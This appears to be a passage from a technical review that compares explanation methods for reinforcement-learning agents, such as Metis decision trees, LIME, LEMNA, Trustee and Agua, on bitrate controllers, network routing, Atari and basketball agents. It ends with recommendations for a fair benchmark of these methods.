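| AuTO, short flows | Thresholds of the queues that handle short flows | 700 | Real numbers |

Metis builds a tree in four steps:

1. Run the network in its environment and record each state with the action the network chose. Covering every possible state would cost too much and would not reflect the states the policy meets.
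2. Train a tree on these pairs and let it make the decisions. When its mistakes lead it away from the network's usual course, return control to the network and record what it does from there. Retrain the tree with the corrections, and repeat until it stays close to the network.
3. Resample the recorded pairs so that states where a bad action would be costly appear more often.
4. Prune the tree by removing branches that add little accuracy for their size.

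In the third step, the probability of drawing a recorded pair is

$$p(s,a) \propto V(s) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are again the expected returns of a state and of an action in that state. The difference measures how much the worst available action would cost. Suppose that with 30 seconds of video in the buffer, the expected return is 50 and the worst bitrate lowers it to 49. With 2 seconds in the buffer, the expected return is 40 and the worst bitrate lowers it to 20. Metis then draws the state with the short buffer 20 times as often, so the tree learns to get it right even at the expense of some harmless errors elsewhere.

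Resampling improved the viewing quality of Pensieve's tree on 73 percent of the recorded network conditions, with a median gain of 1.5 percent over all conditions. It also uses the return to build the tree, whereas LIME and LEMNA fit their surrogates without it. But resampling requires estimates of $V$ and $Q$, and the second step requires an environment in which the tree can safely make mistakes. An analyst who can only query the policy has neither the estimates nor such an environment.

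The final trees made the same decision as the network in 84.3 percent of cases for Pensieve and 93.6 percent for AuTO's long-flow agent. Replacing the networks with the trees reduced Pensieve's viewing quality by less than 0.6 percent and AuTO's performance by less than 2 percent. An operator could therefore use Pensieve's tree in place of the network with little loss of quality. The tree is less useful for explaining why the network made a particular decision, because the two disagreed about one time in six.

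### The test against LIME and LEMNA

To compare the methods, Meng and colleagues used k-means clustering to divide the recorded states into $k$ groups of similar states. They then fitted LIME and LEMNA within each group and measured how well the models reproduced the network's decisions. They varied $k$ from 1 to 50 and repeated the experiment 100 times.

The trees had misprediction rates 1.2 to 1.7 times lower than LIME and LEMNA. If that range holds for each agent, LIME and LEMNA matched Pensieve in about 73 to 81 percent of decisions and the long-flow agent in about 89 to 92 percent. The trees' root mean square errors were 1.2 to 3.2 times lower. On the short-flow agent, LIME's results diverged with five or more clusters. LEMNA was unstable on both AuTO agents. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the states bunching in a few places, which disrupts expectation maximization, the procedure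 that fits LEMNA's mixture.

However, this test measures how well a regression imitates a whole policy, which neither LIME nor LEMNA was designed to do. The regressions were fitted to recorded decisions in many different states, not to altered copies of one state. With $k = 1$, "LIME" is a linear regression of the entire policy. Even with 50 clusters, all the states in a cluster share one set of coefficients, so the test does not measure how well either method explains a single decision.

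A policy with one threshold shows why trees have the advantage. Suppose a player picks the high bitrate whenever the buffer holds more than 10 seconds, and recorded buffer levels are spread evenly between 0 and 30 seconds. A tree needs one split to match every decision. A single linear regression of the choice, coded as 0 or 1, predicts the high bitrate from 11.25 seconds upwards, so it gets about 4 percent of the states wrong. With two clusters, k-means divides the states at 15 seconds, because it groups them by similarity without using the player's decisions. The regression for the lower cluster then switches at about 9.4 seconds and gets 2 percent of all states wrong. More clusters would help, but linear models would still have difficulty with each threshold that a tree can match easily.

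The ranking could be different close to one state, which Meng and colleagues did not test. Suppose Pensieve's probability of choosing the top bitrate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as throughput increases slightly. A linear model fitted near that state can represent the rise. A tree trained to output an action gives the same answer everywhere within a leaf, so it would show no change until throughput crossed a split.

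LEMNA has another problem in new states, because choosing among its regressions requires the output it is supposed to predict, and averaging them gives another linear model. Meng and colleagues do not say which method they used.

LIME's failure on the short-flow agent probably also reflects the test's design. Each regression has 701 coefficients, including the intercept, for every threshold it predicts. If a cluster contains fewer states than that, or states that hardly differ, many sets of coefficients fit the records equally well and may give predictions that are far off for other states. LIME can avoid this problem when it explains a single state, because it can draw as many varied samples as it needs.

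Size does not explain the trees' success on Pensieve. The main tree had 200 leaves, but a tree with 20 still beat the best results of both baselines. A 20-leaf tree has 19 splits, whereas a single linear model that predicts six bitrates from 25 values has 156 coefficients. The AuTO agents needed larger trees. Meng and colleagues used 2,000 leaves for each, and trees with between 200 and 5,000 leaves beat the baselines.

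Meng and colleagues summarise the results of the comparison in their paper's main text, but the details are in an appendix that was not peer reviewed. They claim that LEMNA can only explain recurrent networks, yet they apply it to Pensieve, which they list as a feedforward network. Guo and colleagues had also applied LEMNA to a feedforward network, their PDF classifier. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their own trees cannot faithfully capture recurrent networks, because a tree has no access to the network's memory. The comparison includes no recurrent policy, which would have been the most interesting case for LEMNA.

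### What the operators gained from Metis

The practical experiments are better evidence for trees than the comparison with LIME and LEMNA. Pensieve rarely chose two of its middle bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbit/s. On a steady connection of 3,000 kbit/s, the best policy is to choose 2,850 every time. Pensieve did so for only 0.4 percent of chunks and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree reproduced this fault. Meng and colleagues added examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data until each made up about 1 percent of the data. The corrected tree gave viewers about 1 percent better quality on average than the original network.

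The tree made the fault easier to repair, since it can be retrained in seconds, while the network takes hours. A count of the network's choices is enough to reveal the fault, so the tree wasn't needed to find it. LIME would probably not have revealed it, because an explanation of why the player chose 4,300 in one state doesn't show that the player almost never chooses 2,850.

Meng and colleagues also used the tree to modify the network. The tree's top splits used the previous bitrate, so the researchers connected that input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network. Viewing quality improved by 5.1 percent on average. They report no control in which they connected a different input in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using the tree to choose the input.

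For controllers that plan across a whole network, Metis uses a different method that is closer to LIME in purpose, because it explains one output. RouteNet chooses routes through a network of links. Metis gives each pairing of a route with one of its links a weight $W$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$D(Y_W, Y_I) + \lambda_1 \lVert W \rVert + \lambda_2 H(W)$$

$D$ measures how much the routing decisions change when the weights reduce the inputs, $\lVert W \rVert$ is the sum of the weights, and $H(W)$ is an entropy term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how short and how clear-cut the explanation is. The decisions depend on the pairings that keep a high weight.

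To check these weights, Meng and colleagues compared pairs of alternative routes that leave the chosen route at different points. They expected the alternative that avoids the more heavily weighted link to be slower. This held for 72 percent of 750 comparisons, and another 19 percent came very close. The check relies on measured delays rather than on imitating the network's output, but the experiment didn't include LIME for comparison.

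### LIME on agents that play Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, kept much closer to LIME's original design. They explained individual decisions of four agents, which played Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each explanation was a saliency map, which scores the screen's pixels by importance. For LIME, they tried three algorithms for dividing the screen into patches and filled hidden patches with black.

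They compared it with four other black-box methods:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity** slides a small square over the screen and records how the output changes when the square hides what is beneath it.
- **Noise Sensitivity** blurs small circles and measures the change in the outputs for all actions together.
- **RISE** hides random parts of the screen and scores each pixel by the average output when it is visible.
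- **SARFA** looks for changes that affect the chosen action specifically, and discounts those that also alter the balance among the other actions.

The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of every action and take the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate reflects both how good the situation is and how much better one action is than the others. Suppose the agent estimates a return of 50 for moving left and 49 for moving right, and hiding the score display lowers both estimates by 20. If LIME explains the estimate for "left", it gives the score display a large weight, although the display has no influence on the choice. The display would get zero weight if LIME explained the difference between the two estimates.

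Huber and colleagues found that every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the in-game score, which shows how well the game is going but not where to move. They therefore measured fidelity separately for the chosen action's estimated value and for its advantage, the amount by which that estimate exceeds the value of the state.

The test starts with a fully hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the screen, in the order given by the saliency map. If the map is faithful, the output for the original action should rise quickly. The table shows the area under the curve of this output as pixels are uncovered, averaged over 1,000 states per game, when the hidden pixels are black. The range for LIME covers its three patch algorithms, and the last column shows results for maps with random scores.

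| Game | Output measured | LIME | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Estimate | 2.47–2.83 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| | Advantage | 0.64–0.94 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Estimate | 5.80–7.48 | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 2.13 |
| | Advantage | 0.24–0.71 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Estimate | 2.71–5.12 | 5.65 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
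| | Advantage | 0.26–0.28 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Estimate | 1.02–1.11 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| | Advantage | 0.24–0.29 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

LIME beat the random map in every row and was the best method on Breakout. In the other three games, SARFA did better than LIME on the advantage, which matters most to someone asking why the agent chose a particular action. An analyst could narrow this gap by fitting LIME to the advantage instead of the raw estimate.

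The result depends heavily on what covers the hidden pixels. When Huber and colleagues used random colours instead of black, LIME scored lower than the random map in 16 of 24 comparisons. Occlusion Sensitivity shows the same dependence. On Pac-Man, the version that hid parts of the screen with black scored 3.08 in the black test and 0.54 in the random-colour test, while the version that used grey scored 0.32 and 2.98. The agent and the states were the same, so the score reflects how well the method's replacement colour suits the test's.

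A high score may not even indicate fidelity. Huber and colleagues divided each estimate by the one for the complete screen, so every estimate curve ends at 1. LIME's 7.48 on Breakout means that the agent, on average, valued partly hidden screens more than seven times as highly as the real one. A few states with estimates near zero could cause this, as could the agent's reaction to screens it had never seen. In either case, the score is weak evidence that LIME found what the agent relies on in the real game.

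In another experiment, Huber and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. LIME's maps changed as they should by two measures of similarity, but remained very similar by a third, which compares the edges in the maps. This is probably because LIME cuts a given screen into the same patches whatever the network does, so the edges between patches stay in place. A viewer could mistake those edges for something the agent has recognised.

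The settings also influenced the comparison. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on ten states, judged them by the uncovering test itself, and chose the best that took no more than about three seconds per map. Without the time limit, LIME, Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA would all have scored higher on those states. LIME was the slowest method overall and took up to 34 seconds with one of its patch algorithms.

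### Agents that receive rows of numbers

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested the tabular version of LIME on four agents. Three played simple games, and the fourth controlled a player in the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty. The paper compared LIME with six other methods, including integrated gradients, SARFA and the paper's own TabularSHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees.

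Xiong and colleagues ran two kinds of fidelity test. In one, they set features to zero and checked how often the agent still chose the same action. In the other, they added a little random noise to them and measured how much the agent's output changed. They ran both tests on the features the explanation ranked highest and on those it ranked lowest. The table shows LIME's rank among the seven methods, where 1 is best.

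| Agent | Values in the state | Highest-ranked set to zero | Lowest-ranked set to zero | Noise on highest-ranked | Noise on lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 | 3 | 5 (tied) | 3 | 5 |

LIME did well on the largest agent, although the paper concludes that perturbation-based methods generally perform poorly. Adding noise to the features LIME ranked lowest changed the output by 0.27 on average, compared with at least 0.66 for every other method.

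The two tests give opposite results on Cart Pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The agent's state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The table compares LIME with TabularSHAP.

| Test on Cart Pole | LIME | TabularSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Same action after setting highest-ranked features to zero | 61% | 13% |
| Same action after setting lowest-ranked features to zero | 56% | 96% |
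| Change in output after noise on highest-ranked features | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Change in output after noise on lowest-ranked features | 0.33 | 0.52 |

A faithful ranking should give a lower number in the first row than in the second, and a higher number in the third than in the fourth. TabularSHAP passes the test that sets features to zero but fails the one that adds noise, while LIME does the reverse. The tests measure different things. In this game, zero means a centred, motionless cart with an upright pole, so setting a feature to zero moves it to its ideal value. Adding noise shows how the agent responds to a slightly different reading, which makes the noise test more relevant to an engineer worried about sensor errors.

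The scoring also favours LIME, integrated gradients and the methods based on SHAP. These produce both positive and negative values, so Xiong and colleagues ranked features by signed value and by absolute value, then kept the better result. SARFA and the other saliency method give only positive values, so each had only one possible ranking.

To test stability, Xiong and colleagues changed the state slightly and compared the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the state. LIME was the least stable of the seven methods on Dunk City Dynasty and Flappy Bird, and ranked fourth and fifth on the other two agents. LIME's random sampling and its bins could both contribute to this instability.

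On the basketball agent, LIME took about 10 seconds to explain each state, while TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds. At that rate, LIME would need more than two days to explain all 18,889 recorded decisions. TabularSHAP's figure presumably excludes the time to train the trees, which matters little across thousands of explanations but would be significant for just one. TabularSHAP also explains the trees' decisions, so its explanations can be wrong where the trees don't match the agent.

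Xiong and colleagues also describe how a local attribution helped engineers correct a computer-controlled fighter in the game Naraka: Bladepoint. The fighter kept attacking twice before using a special skill, although experts attack only once. TabularSHAP attributed the second attack mainly to the skill being unavailable. The engineers traced this to a programming error that marked the skill as unavailable after an attack. Once they corrected the error, the fighter learned the expert sequence. LIME might have found the same cause, since the explanation only had to identify one input in one state.

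### Trustee and Agua

Large trees are difficult to read, and two trees trained on different samples of the same decisions may use different rules. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a method designed to produce trees that are faithful, small and stable. It works with any model and measures fidelity by how closely the tree's predictions match the model's.

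For stability, Trustee builds several candidate trees and keeps the one that agrees most with the others on average. Suppose trees A and B make the same decision for 90 percent of inputs, A and C for 80 percent, and B and C for 70 percent. The averages are 85 percent for A, 80 for B and 75 for C, so Trustee keeps A. This makes Trustee less likely to keep an unusual tree, though all the candidates could still be wrong about the network in the same way.

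Jacobs and colleagues consider LIME, SHAP and LEMNA unsuitable for deciding whether to trust a model, because the conclusion depends on which decisions an analyst examines. For example, explanations of ten ordinary decisions might all look sensible while the model relies on a misleading shortcut in other cases. This is a fair objection to using these methods to judge a whole model, but it doesn't show that any of the ten explanations is wrong, and it matters little when an analyst wants to explain one known decision.

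*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that even Trustee's trees could be hard to use. For Gelato, a bitrate controller trained by reinforcement learning, the full tree had 195 decision nodes. Pruning reduced it to 61, but one decision still involved checking seven conditions on the buffer, chunk sizes and video quality at different times. An operator would have to work out from these conditions that the connection had become poor.

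Agua instead explains decisions by concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer" and "extreme network degradation". A language model proposes the concepts from a survey paper on the subject, and the operator can edit the list. The language model also describes recorded inputs in words, and Agua scores how closely each description matches each concept. It then trains a surrogate of the form

$$f'(x) = W^\top \delta(x) + b$$

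where $\delta(x)$ is the list of concept scores for state $x$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The explanation of a decision lists how much each concept contributes to the output. Like LIME, Agua ends with a linear formula, but the formula covers all states and its inputs are concepts instead of raw measurements. It calculates the concept scores from the controller's internal representation of the state, so it is not a black-box method.

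The surrogate's fidelity was above 0.93 for a bitrate controller, a congestion controller and a detector of network attacks, and exceeded Trustee's by up to 0.69. These figures measure how well the surrogate reproduces the outputs, not whether the concept names are right. Because the concept scores come from the controller's own representation, they could predict its output even if the score labelled "volatile network throughput" tracked something else.

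Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst argue in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* that Agua assumes its list of concepts completely covers the model's reasoning but offers no way to check this. If a controller relied on the time of day and no concept mentioned it, Agua's explanation could still look plausible. LIME's explanations are less convenient to read, but they name inputs that the controller receives.

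### What a fair baseline test would need

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* recommends one kind of benchmark for comparing explanations of the same type, such as two decision trees, and another for comparing explanations of any type on a shared task. Comparing LIME or LEMNA with a tree requires the second kind. For a single decision, a suitable task is to predict how the policy would respond to a change in the state, such as whether the player would still pick the high bitrate if throughput were 2.8 Mbit/s instead of 3.1. LIME and LEMNA can predict this from the regressions they fitted around the original state, and a tree can predict it by following the path for the altered state. Researchers should score the predictions on altered states that no method used for fitting, and report results separately for small and large changes. A second test could measure how well each method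 predicts the policy's decisions across all states, where the tree would probably do better.

LIME and LEMNA would have to run as their designers intended, with new perturbed samples for every decision. The results for LIME should cover several perturbation sizes, both with and without bins. For LEMNA, researchers should identify the program they used and include versions with a single regression and without the fused lasso. The order of the inputs matters too. Neighbouring values in Pensieve's series of past throughputs may well need similar coefficients. But the last throughput and the first download time are unrelated measurements, and they are neighbours only because someone put them in that order.

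Every method should explain the same output. For an agent that estimates returns, this would normally be the advantage of the chosen action over an alternative. The methods also need comparable limits on queries, computing time and explanation length. If the tree's designers are allowed to use a simulator and estimates of future returns, researchers should disclose this, because many users of black-box methods have neither.

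The Atari and Cart Pole results show that a test should remove features in more than one way, including some ways that none of the compared methods uses itself. If a simulator is available, researchers can change the simulated situation and have the simulator generate the complete state. For example, slowing the simulated connection changes the download times and the buffer along with the throughput.

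At least one policy in the test should have a known rule. Researchers could build a player that ignores the buffer and check which methods give the buffer no weight. They could build a second player that requires both a full buffer and a fast connection, to test whether a method can represent conditions that have an effect only together. The comparison should also include random rankings and occlusion of one feature at a time, since a more elaborate method ought to beat both.

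According to the survey, tests with people are also essential. Participants could receive LIME's coefficients, LEMNA's, the tree's path or no explanation, and then predict the policy's action in altered states. Another group could search for a planted fault, such as the false "unavailable" signal in the fighting game. The group without explanations is important because people who watch an agent long enough may find the fault on their own.
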